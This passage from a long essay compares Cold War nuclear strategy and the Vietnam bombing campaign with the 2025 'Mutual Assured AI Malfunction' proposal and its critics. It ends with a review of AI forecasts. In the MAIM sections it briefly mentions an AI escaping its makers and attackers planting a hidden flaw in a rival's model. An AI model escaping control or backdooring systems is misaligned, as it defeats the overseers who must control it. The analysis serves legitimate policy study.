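| 4 | On warning that an attack is under way | Nuclear forces and other military targets outside cities | Cities |
| 5 | On warning that an attack is under way | All three groups | Nothing |

The president could also leave out China or any of the Soviet Union's allies. This was an improvement, because a war over Berlin no longer had to include an attack on China.

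But if the options conflicted, the planners were to favour the fifth. Option 3 had the lowest priority, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that anyone would ever use it. The instructions still called for a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage to most nuclear targets, and for enough weapons to significantly damage 70 per cent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. Planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. When SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962, American commanders had committed 3,419 weapons to it. That total, which excludes the weapons of NATO's commander in Europe, was higher than in SIOP-62.

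The plan also lacked much of what a limited war would require. The United States had too few missiles to keep any in reserve. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, Power's deputy until January 1962, doubted that communications would survive an attack and preferred to trust the local commander to do his best with what he had. That was probably realistic, but a commander without orders could hardly fight a finely controlled war.

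McNamara accepted SIOP-63 without revision and praised Power's staff. The plan was in force during the Cuban missile crisis. Burr concludes that the overkill remained and that McNamara did not try to restructure it again. Presidents did not get smaller nuclear options until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

### From "no cities" to assured destruction

McNamara explained the thinking behind the options to NATO ministers in a secret speech in Athens in May 1962, then in public at the University of Michigan in June. He said the goal in a nuclear war should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population" (McNamara (1962), in *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*). Kaufmann, who had developed the idea at RAND, helped write both speeches.

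The argument for sparing cities came from the theory of bargaining. A government whose cities are still standing has something to lose, which gives it a reason to spare the other side's cities and stop fighting. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Kaufmann briefed Power on this at SAC in 1960. Power answered that if two Americans and one Russian were alive at the end of the war, America would have won. Kaufmann replied that Power had better make sure the two Americans were a man and a woman.

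Kaufmann won the exchange, but his theory depended on Soviet leaders noticing American restraint and copying it. Strategic Air Command's historian wrote that nobody knew whether they would. Holding back was much harder for Soviet leaders than for Kennedy, because their smaller force was more exposed to a first strike. Counterforce attacks also work best before the enemy has fired, which is why two of the five options were pre-emptive. Burr reports that former Soviet generals and officials said, in interviews declassified long afterwards, that they had consistently feared an American first strike in a crisis. They also said that for years they had thought they needed to be able to strike first.

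McNamara soon stopped emphasising "no cities". European allies disliked it, and the Air Force used it to ask for more missiles and a new bomber. Counterforce sets no natural limit on how many weapons to buy, because each new Soviet missile is another target.

He turned instead to "assured destruction", the ability to absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker as a functioning society. In early 1965 he suggested that killing a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroying two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. By 1968 he had lowered this to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* notes that he also wanted forces to limit damage to America and its allies if deterrence failed.

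McNamara's analysts estimated what different numbers of one-megaton weapons would do if they reached the Soviet Union. The last column follows from their figures.

| Weapons delivered | Soviet dead | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per 100 extra weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15 per cent | 59 per cent | 37 million |
| 200 | 52 million | 21 per cent | 72 per cent | 15 million |
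| 400 | 74 million | 30 per cent | 76 per cent | 11 million |
| 800 | 96 million | 39 per cent | 77 per cent | 5.5 million |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47 per cent | 77 per cent | 2.5 million |

Beyond 400 weapons, doubling the number destroys little more industry. Brodie had predicted such diminishing returns in 1946. McNamara could use the table to refuse the services' requests, but it did not show how much destruction would deter Soviet leaders. He chose his percentages largely because the curve flattened there.

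McNamara also wanted a wide margin for error. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he said planners had to assume "a worst plausible case" for both the enemy's forces and intentions. He also admitted that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have built so many weapons. RAND had likewise tested its proposals against worst-case assumptions during the missile gap.

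### How much the civilians changed

Assured destruction was a rule for buying weapons, and SAC never used it to choose targets. Most targets remained military throughout the 1960s, even though the public heard that American policy was to threaten cities.

Rosenberg's article "The Origins of Overkill" (1983) helps explain this by describing how SAC's planners in the 1950s worked with little guidance from above and kept finding targets for a growing stockpile. On this account, the size of the stockpile and SAC's routines mattered much more than anything Brodie or Wohlstetter wrote. But Rosenberg thought civilian control could have some effect. In remarks published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, he said that American reliance on nuclear weapons was largely unconstrained until 1960 and that leaders imposed a variety of checks from 1961.

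Kuklick is more dismissive of the theorists. He argues that the most influential strategists were those who understood politics, and that the others mostly justified policies that governments had adopted for political reasons. One of his examples is the written statement of national security policy that Nitze's staff had wanted. Walt Rostow, an economist from MIT, produced a version at the State Department. McNamara's civilians said it should be thrown away, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought it foolish to imagine a strategy separate from the decisions of the president and his advisers.

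The number of Minuteman missiles supports Kuklick. According to the journalist David Halberstam, Kennedy asked McNamara why he wanted 950 when the White House staff thought 450 would do the same job. McNamara agreed with the staff, but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without "getting murdered". If Halberstam's account is right, politics largely set the total, and the criteria for assured destruction were used to explain it.

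Kuklick's view fits SIOP-63 less well, because Power intended to reuse the old instructions and probably would have if civilians had not insisted on new ones. The civilians changed the options on paper and how the Pentagon compared weapons, but they had much less effect on how many weapons SAC would use or what those weapons would do to people on the ground.

### The theory of graduated pressure

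Kaufmann had never expected the United States to fight a nuclear war, and he wanted it to spend more on conventional forces. In 1956 he judged that "a hundred Koreas would still be cheaper than an American-Soviet exchange" of nuclear blows, as quoted in *Realistically imagining the unimaginable*, Li's (2018) thesis on his career. Several other civilians agreed. Rosen's *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War* traces American ideas about limited war to a small group of scholars and analysts in the mid-1950s, including Schelling.

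By early 1964 the government of South Vietnam was losing to the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency that North Vietnam directed and supplied. American officials considered bombing the North to make it end that support. Under a policy of graduated pressure, the United States would begin with light raids, then pause or bomb harder depending on how the North behaved.

The reasoning resembles Schelling's account of threats. Let V be the value North Vietnam's leaders place on continuing the war, D the future damage they expect if they continue, and d the damage they expect if they stop. They have a reason to stop only if

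D − d > V.

The formula does not count damage already done, because an enemy might give way to save a factory that is still standing but has no reason to do so for one in ruins. So the bomber should leave valuable targets alone at first, make clear that worse is coming, and convince the enemy that the bombing will end if he complies. The demand also has to be clear enough for both sides to know when the enemy has met it.

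Everything then depends on V. Rostow argued in February 1964 that Ho Chi Minh, the North's president, had an industrial complex to protect and was no longer a guerrilla with nothing to lose. That November, a panel of intelligence officers told the administration that the North's economy was overwhelmingly agricultural and decentralised, and that its leaders would probably accept some damage in a test of wills. The panel was closer to the truth. North Vietnam's leaders had fought France for eight years and regarded uniting the country as their life's work, so V was enormous. They had so little industry that D could be very large only if the Americans were willing to kill huge numbers of civilians.

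### Schelling, McNaughton and Rolling Thunder

John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor, had worked with Schelling on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe. In 1964 he took over International Security Affairs at the Pentagon and became one of McNamara's closest advisers on Vietnam. Ellsberg became McNaughton's special assistant. That autumn McNaughton helped draft a proposal for a "progressive squeeze", in which bombing would increase in steps while the United States offered to negotiate.

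Kaplan has made the strongest case against Schelling, in an article excerpted by History News Network as *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*. He writes that Schelling played a "crucial role" in forming the strategy, and that President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara adopted Schelling's concept in early 1964.

Kaplan also gives an example to the contrary. McNaughton asked Schelling what the United States should demand that North Vietnam stop doing. It had to be something the North could stop, that the Americans could confirm had stopped, and that the North could not simply resume once the bombing ended. After more than an hour, the two men had found no answer. Schelling did advise limiting the bombing to three weeks, reasoning that if it had not worked by then, it never would.

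The sociologist Todd Gitlin went further than Kaplan. As a student, he had played in one of Schelling's experimental games and had suggested stopping when he and his opponent were both ahead. An assistant was startled that they were "dividing up the world". Gitlin went straight from this story to the millions of deaths in Southeast Asia. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) called this unfair and held that people had exaggerated Schelling's part in the war, though he had been wrong to trust that force could send clear signals.

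McNaughton was a friend of Schelling's and probably borrowed his reasoning, but Johnson had other motives for bombing gradually. Chinese troops had entered the Korean War in 1950 as American forces approached China's border, and Johnson did not want China to intervene again. General Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also favoured a gradual campaign. Kuklick thinks that officials had misread the Cuban missile crisis as a victory for careful escalation and applied the same formula to Vietnam in very different circumstances.

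Johnson began the sustained bombing, Operation Rolling Thunder, on 2 March 1965. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2025) describes him as reluctant, but hopeful that steadily heavier attacks might break the North's morale. According to *The Pentagon Papers*, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, the bombing, the use of American jets in the South and the arrival of ground troops brought no immediate turnabout. Johnson continued the bombing for three years and eight months, far beyond Schelling's three weeks. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* puts the total at more than 350,000 combat sorties. North Vietnam sent more troops south in 1968 than it had in 1965.

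### What the generals wanted

In April 1964 the Joint Chiefs listed 94 targets in North Vietnam, and the Air Force wanted to hit them at once and hard, for shock as well as damage, according to Weapons and Warfare. In August 1965 McNamara rejected another Joint Chiefs proposal for strategic attacks. Many officers have since argued that civilians lost the air war by limiting the bombing.

The generals had long wanted to destroy the North's oil supply, and this part of their advice got a fair test. In June 1966 Johnson let them bomb the main storage sites near Hanoi and Haiphong, and within about a month the raids had destroyed about 70 per cent of the large storage tanks. But the North had already spread much of its fuel around the country in drums, and men and supplies kept flowing to the South. Johnson later approved most of the remaining targets, and the results were no better.

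By then the North had had a year to prepare, as a defender of the generals could point out, but a sudden attack in 1965 probably would not have made Ho abandon the war, and it would have carried a greater risk of fighting China. A defender could also cite 1972, when much heavier bombing helped to stop an invasion and preceded a peace agreement. But the North was then fighting with tanks and artillery that needed a great deal of fuel, and the United States was asking for less, since the agreement let Northern troops stay in the South.

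Soldiers also designed the ground war. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in South Vietnam, planned to kill enemy troops faster than the communists could replace them. Enthoven's office analyzed the plan in 1967 and found that the enemy started most of the fights. Communist commanders could therefore keep their losses below the number of new recruits by fighting less, and the plan could not succeed as long as they did. In 1966, a group of scientists working for the Pentagon had similarly found that the air war had no measurable effect on the North's ability to support operations in the South at the existing level.

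The civilians were still good at questions they could answer by counting. Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases had been of this kind, because its main result held whatever Soviet leaders intended. But however carefully the civilians chose targets in Vietnam, graduated pressure would fail if they misjudged how much Ho and his colleagues would endure. The generals who wanted to bomb harder also had to estimate this, and they did not have a better answer.

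### Asking the Viet Cong

In 1964 McNaughton's office wanted to know who the Viet Cong were and why they fought. Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, two political scientists who had worked in Vietnam before, led a RAND team that interviewed prisoners, defectors and suspects. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* drew on 145 of these interviews from July to December. Zasloff and Donnell described a disciplined movement whose members believed they were fighting for their country's independence and for social justice. When they briefed McNaughton, he reportedly said that if they were right, the United States was on the side that was going to lose.

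Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on Soviet civil defence, then took over the project. He asked more about the effects of air power and concluded that bombing and shelling were wearing down the Viet Cong's morale. He also thought villagers often blamed the guerrillas for attracting the bombs. Officials in Washington and Saigon welcomed these findings, and Gouré briefed McNamara and many visiting generals. *User's Guide to the Rand Interviews in Vietnam* (Davison, 1972) lists the main report of this phase, by Gouré, Anthony Russo and Douglas Scott, under February 1966.

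Prisoners and defectors are a poor sample for measuring morale. Suppose that 5 per cent of guerrillas have lost heart, and that they are ten times as likely as the others to end up in an interview room. Their share of the people interviewed will be

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) ≈ 34 per cent.

(The numbers are invented.) An analyst who took the sample at face value would think the Viet Cong were close to collapse.

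Konrad Kellen, a refugee from Nazi Germany who had studied enemy morale during the Second World War, joined the project and read the same transcripts. In *Saigon, 1965*, Gladwell plays a recording in which Kellen says he quickly felt that Gouré was "extremely partisan" for the South. Gladwell has often told of a captured officer who said he did not think the Viet Cong could win, which Gouré's side took as a sign of despair. Later in the interview the officer said he did not think the Americans could win either, and Kellen concluded that men like him would go on fighting without expecting victory. Kellen's June 1966 profile of North Vietnamese soldiers described them as very hard to break. The sample favoured Gouré's conclusion, which makes the determination Kellen found in it more convincing.

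The dispute split RAND. Colleagues accused Gouré of telling the Air Force, still RAND's main client, what it wanted to hear, though Zasloff and Donnell had already reported unwelcome findings from the same project. In 1967 Rowen became RAND's president and Gouré lost control of the interviews. In 1969 Kellen, Ellsberg and four colleagues publicly called for the United States to withdraw from Vietnam within a year.

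McNamara eventually wrote that he had been wrong about the war. Kuklick notes that McNamara blamed the tragedy on a lack of "social knowledge", as if nobody could have supplied it. But Zasloff and Donnell had briefed his department on the Viet Cong's determination in December 1964, nearly three months before Rolling Thunder began.

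## Superintelligence Strategy and its proposal for deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by three American authors, proposed that states threaten to sabotage any rival that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The sabotage would start gently, escalate in steps and stop if the rival gave up, much as McNamara's officials had planned the bombing of North Vietnam. The paper takes nuclear strategy as its model and invokes Herman Kahn. It calls the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

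*Superintelligence Strategy* has three authors, and only Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, comes from the AI-risk community. His co-authors, as McKay notes in *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Schmidt had chaired a federal commission on AI and national security, so he comes closest of the three to being a professional strategist. Some people probably read the paper because of Schmidt, which makes its reception an imperfect test of how governments and experts receive AI-risk strategists.

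Others in the community had already suggested attacking data centres. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, called in TIME for an international halt to frontier AI development and wrote that the signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That article is the starting point for David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky wanted force used to enforce a treaty, whereas MAIM could start without one.

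### How the threat would work

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument and answered its critics. (Adam Khoja works on policy at the Center for AI Safety.) The reasoning has five steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent and field new weapons much faster than its rivals. It might even find a way to disable their nuclear forces.
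2. It would most likely get there through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could grow until nobody could catch up.
3. Rivals would be in danger either way. If the leader kept control of its AI, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, the AI could threaten everyone.
4. A rival that sees a recursion coming therefore has a strong reason to disrupt it.
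5. The leader expects this and does not try, or agrees to go slowly and let others check.

This argument depends on the gap between states' AI capabilities rather than on any particular level of AI. A defender of the paper made this point in a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's critical article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He added that even stealing a rival's model is arguably a kind of "maiming attack", since it narrows the gap.

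The attacks could be far more violent than theft. Delaney (2025) ranks them by severity in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the whole debate. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs and unattributed sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables. Assassinating leading researchers and launching missile strikes are more severe. The most severe are nuclear attacks, in which a state might bomb AI sites or explode a weapon high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across a continent. A state would start with the mildest attacks and escalate only if its rival carried on. Kahn had made such "escalation ladders" famous in 1965 with a ladder that had 44 rungs.

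Deterrence by sabotage requires each side to be able to see and damage the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think both sides can do so at present. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to preserve much of this vulnerability, and recommend building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections and avoiding hardening that a rival might read as a drastic escalation. Wohlstetter, by contrast, had told the Air Force to make its bombers less vulnerable to attack.

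MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The others are nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists, and competitiveness, which includes making more chips in the United States. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post that presented the paper, recommends security that is terrorist-proof rather than superpower-proof. This makes nonproliferation compatible with deterrence, because foreign states could not watch or sabotage a laboratory that their intelligence services could not enter. Competitiveness is harder to reconcile with deterrence. If fragile chip supplies help make sabotage possible, American chip factories would remove one of the weaknesses on which MAIM relies.

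*Superintelligence Strategy* was also unclear about whether it was a forecast or a recommendation. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the newspaper-length version in TIME, predicted that MAIM would become "the default regime". In the *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, the director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's lobbying arm, called the paper "a call to action". The paper was meant as both, but the forecast needs evidence that governments will make these threats, and the recommendation needs evidence that the world would be safer if they did.

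### Sabotage compared with retaliation

Under nuclear deterrence, a state lets its rival build weapons and threatens to retaliate if the rival uses them. Under MAIM, a state would strike before its rival had attacked anyone, because of what the rival might soon be able to do. AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation very likely, and found that most of them are, or might be, absent from a contest over AI.

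| Condition | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | Launching a weapon | No single step crosses it |
| Visibility | Radar and satellites see missiles coming | A state might hide projects, and capabilities are hard to judge from outside |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Surviving forces | Enough weapons survive to hit back | Unknown |
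| Effective response | The attacker cannot stop the reply | The owner can rebuild a data centre or train elsewhere |
| Control | Warheads do nothing until someone launches them | The AI might escape its makers |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few officials have adopted the theory |

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that critics were holding MAIM to the standards of a different kind of deterrence. A state that sabotages a project does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can deter a rival even if nobody could prove who did it. They suggested American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a better comparison.

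This is a fair answer on surviving forces but a weaker one on attribution, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it is approaching a limit. If Chinese agents corrupted an American training run and the engineers mistook the damage for a software fault, the United States would learn nothing about China's limits.

The comparison with Iran also lacks much of the appeal of the comparison with MAD, whose prestige comes from decades without a nuclear war. Attacks on other countries' weapons programmes have a much more mixed record. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded his nuclear programme and hid it.

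Strategists distinguish a pre-emptive attack, on an enemy who seems about to strike, from a preventive one, on an enemy who may later become too strong. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly write about pre-emption, but bombing a data centre because of what its AI might make possible in a year would be preventive. American leaders considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union while it was building its first bombs, and John von Neumann, the founder of game theory, favoured one, but the leaders decided against it. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States during the four-year American atomic monopoly either, and worked on its own bomb instead.

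The authors wrote in TIME that rivals would not stand idly by if an American monopoly on power were imminent. The American atomic monopoly of the 1940s looks like the closest precedent, and the Soviet Union responded to it by racing to catch up. The precedent is not decisive, because an arsenal of about 50 bombs gave the United States far less power than the authors expect from superintelligence. Still, a reader who knew this history would have asked why a rival would respond differently this time.

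### RAND's reply

RAND published a reply, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), on 13 March 2025, about a week after *Superintelligence Strategy*. Eighty years earlier, RAND's founders had gathered civilians to tell officers about a new weapon, but this time three RAND political scientists were the professionals assessing an outsider's idea. They doubted that states could carry out the threat of sabotage, that states would know when to do so, and that the threat would deter anyone. They also thought that attempting sabotage could start a war.

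*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, later summarised the objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis added technical reasons to doubt that sabotage could stop an AI project. Developers measure a model's performance throughout training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Something as simple as switching off the power would stop a worm spreading through computers of different makes and owners. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, with players acting for the two governments, sabotage by both sides slowed AI development but never stopped it.

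Delaney gives the best arguments that sabotage could work. Computing power for AI is still concentrated in a few places, and protecting it would take time that a rival could use to catch up. Attackers might also plant a hidden flaw in a model, or just claim that they had, so that its owners would be afraid to use it for military work. Sabotage might therefore cause a delay, which would be useful if the time went into making AI safer or negotiating, but a delay falls far short of the "assured malfunction" in the proposal's name.

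RAND's strategists saw no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. Wildeford and Delaney called this problem "salami slicing", because a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one of them to justify a war. MAIM needs the kind of clear, checkable demand that Schelling and McNaughton failed to find for North Vietnam.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI helps people. They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence. The essay from MIRI objects that this is the latest point at which a state could react. Moving the line earlier would be hard, because a company that makes its next model better at programming also makes it better at AI research, whatever the company intended, and engineers can keep improving a model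 in unpredictable ways after training.

Superintelligence Strategy next suggests inspections, which a state could obtain by threatening sabotage. Abecassis found this circular, because the state would have to threaten to attack if a rival crossed a line that the state could not monitor until the threat had succeeded. To avoid this, it would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, which looks more like blackmail than self-defence.

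Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how bad the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. They are right that deterrence can survive some vagueness, but Wildeford and Delaney had already used the same policy, from the 2018 nuclear posture review, against MAIM. If a big enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, China has a strong reason not to sabotage an American data centre. The example supports both arguments, but it hurts MAIM more than it helps, because MAIM depends on China being willing to take that risk.

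Rehman and colleagues questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter. They observed that a state which gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well race and hope to avoid sabotage. They also pointed out that a state which reached superintelligence quickly enough could use it to block the attack.

Some algebra shows what the threat would have to achieve. Let G be the value of winning the race, C the cost of the attempt, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and P any further harm that the attackers do. Racing is a bad bet when

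(1 − q) × G < C + P.

If winning is worth 100 times the cost of trying and the attackers do no further harm, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time to deter a rival. If it succeeds half the time, the further harm has to be at least 49 times the cost of the project. Abecassis used deterrence theory's distinction between *denial*, which means convincing a rival that an attempt will fail, and *punishment*, which means making the rival suffer even if the attempt succeeds. Denial is usually less dangerous. But because sabotage probably cannot deny a rival something so valuable, taking MAIM seriously would push a government towards punishment, and so towards a wider war.

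The RAND objection goes too far in one respect. Under MAIM, a state would have to give up only the most dangerous way of developing AI. If it complied, it would keep its data centres and the business they do. If it refused, it might lose them, so it has more to lose by refusing. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined rival would at least have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. If it also refused inspections, they say, other states would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. That does not follow, because a government might bury its data centres either to prepare for dominance or because it had read that other countries planned to attack them. RAND spent the 1950s urging the United States to protect its bombers for purely defensive reasons.

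Mazarr thought the worst feature of MAIM was that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what the RAND reply called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Jason Ross Arnold examined the difficulty of monitoring a rival's progress in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but a rival may advance through better algorithms, which do not show up in photographs. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised.

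Arnold feared both missed breakthroughs and false alarms. Schelling's comparison between the cost of wrongly attacking and the cost of wrongly waiting shows why false alarms would be so dangerous. Suppose a government believes that waiting too long means permanent subjugation, and counts this as 100 times worse than a needless attack. It will then attack at any probability above about 1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the rival is close to a breakthrough, and that the intelligence services sound the alarm in 90 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of false ones. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is

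(0.02 × 0.9)/(0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16 per cent.

About five alarms in six would be false, and the government would attack every time. (The numbers are invented.)

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. They are mostly right. The threshold of 1 per cent follows from what the government thinks it stands to lose, and escalation ladders and inspections could reduce the danger.

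But a government will behave this way only if it accepts the theory. If it thought that waiting wrongly was only twice as bad as attacking wrongly, its threshold would be 33 per cent and it would ignore the same alarm. Delaney says that supporters of MAIM should, among other things, want China to be more concerned about a race to superintelligence. Raising that concern lowers China's threshold for an attack. This may be justified if the danger is real, but Wohlstetter and Rowen also thought in 1959 that they were describing a danger that already existed.

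A threat against large, visible data centres gives states a reason to build smaller, hidden ones. Wildeford and Delaney, who said that some of their points built on the RAND reply, expected that developers might spread training over many sites or move it underground. They suggested that a defiant United States could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres and keep China uncertain about its progress. They called this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments agree not to hide or harden their data centres, and to concentrate their computing power where others can see it, but states that trusted each other enough to sign such an agreement would have much less need of MAIM.

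Delaney tried to put a number on the forecast. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would come to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thought it 60 per cent likely that China would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by six months, and, if it did, 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent.

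Delaney treats the steps as largely independent but also says China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back, so the estimate is rough. It is still more useful than an argument over whether MAIM "works". A one-in-four chance would be high for a forecast of attacks between nuclear powers, but it is low for a policy meant to keep the peace.

### Riding out the attack

In early 2026 Mazarr offered an alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and hide, disperse, harden and duplicate its own systems so that they would be difficult to destroy. He argued that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to stay permanently ready to do so.

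Frelinger and Mueller (2026) made a similar proposal for RAND in April, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They too want to make the American AI industry more resilient. Their advice closely resembles Wohlstetter's and draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

Deterrence by sabotage has a weakness that nuclear deterrence did not. Putting missiles in silos protects a country's ability to retaliate without threatening a rival that has no plans to attack, but hardening a data centre protects the work inside, which might be an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. If the rival mainly fears that the project will succeed, protecting the project from attack will not reassure the rival.

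Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and its benefits to take years to turn into usable power. In that case, no single advance would let one country dominate the others, and threats of war would be dangerous and pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursive AI improvement could create a lead within months or years that rivals could never close. If they are right, RAND's strategy would protect the data centres and leave the losing side desperate.

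The professionals and the outsider disagree most about how fast AI research will go once AI does it. Expertise in deterrence does not help much with that question. Mazarr also expected true superintelligence to need new approaches to training, beyond the current kind of language model, a claim for AI researchers to judge.

Other writers lean towards international agreements. An undated forum proposal, *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, would extend MAIM to many countries, under an international organisation that controls computing power. In November 2026, Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both governments. That is plausible if the winner of a race would probably lose control of its AI, but if each side believes it could win safely, they again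 face the prisoners' dilemma.

### What took a strategist's training

Any careful reader could have seen that the red lines were vague, that sabotage might fail, and that states would hide what others threatened to bomb. "Superintelligence Strategy" anticipated some of these problems, since much of its advice on maintaining MAIM concerns clearer communication and better inspection.

It is harder to say how much of the rest the AI-policy critics would have found without help. Wildeford and Delaney thanked RAND's strategists in a footnote. Abecassis published a month after the RAND reply and based his checklist of conditions for successful deterrence partly on *Understanding Deterrence*, an earlier work by Mazarr. He used it to write what is probably the most thorough criticism of MAIM, including the circular threat and the slide from denial to punishment. A professional strategist had supplied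 questions that Abecassis, an outsider who understood AI, could answer in more detail, including what engineers do when a training run goes wrong.

Mazarr's objection that MAIM reverses the logic it is meant to copy is the one that most clearly required training. A layman who knows MAD only as a balance of terror will find the analogy natural. Someone who has read Wohlstetter and Schelling knows that the terror was supposed to be stable because first strikes would fail. The Modern War Institute had this sort of mistake in mind when it advised people who work on AI to use the nuclear literature for problems such as mutual vulnerability, but to read it with discernment. Still, the knowledge is not secret or especially difficult, and civilian newcomers, including Schelling, worked it out in the 1950s.

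Both sides paid attention to each other's arguments. Hendrycks and Khoja quoted RAND's objections and answered most of them. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, recorded the article by Rehman and colleagues for its students. In September 2025, Perry World House and RAND brought together papers by experts on AI, international relations and national security in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, which examined what might make such a race unstable.

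The exchange over MAIM covered China much less than its role in the theory requires. Abecassis asked for more work on how Chinese leaders differ from American ones in strategic culture and tolerance for risk, and Delaney noted that influential people in China seem more sceptical that current methods will lead to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports find that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If the Chinese government agrees, it has no reason to make the threat that MAIM predicts. Nobody in the exchange had interviewed Chinese officials about their views, as Zasloff and Donnell had interviewed the Viet Cong.

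## AI-risk researchers as forecasters and as RAND analysts

RAND's political scientists and Dan Hendrycks disagreed most over how fast AI would improve once it did AI research. Members of the AI-risk community have for years published forecasts on such questions with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts. A good record would be one of the two best reasons to listen to them. The other is that some of them, and people who share their worries, now work at institutions, including RAND, that advise governments on security.

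### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk. In October 2026 he compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives these examples among others:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
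| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 40 per cent at the end of 2025, 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes four times in five | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
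| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
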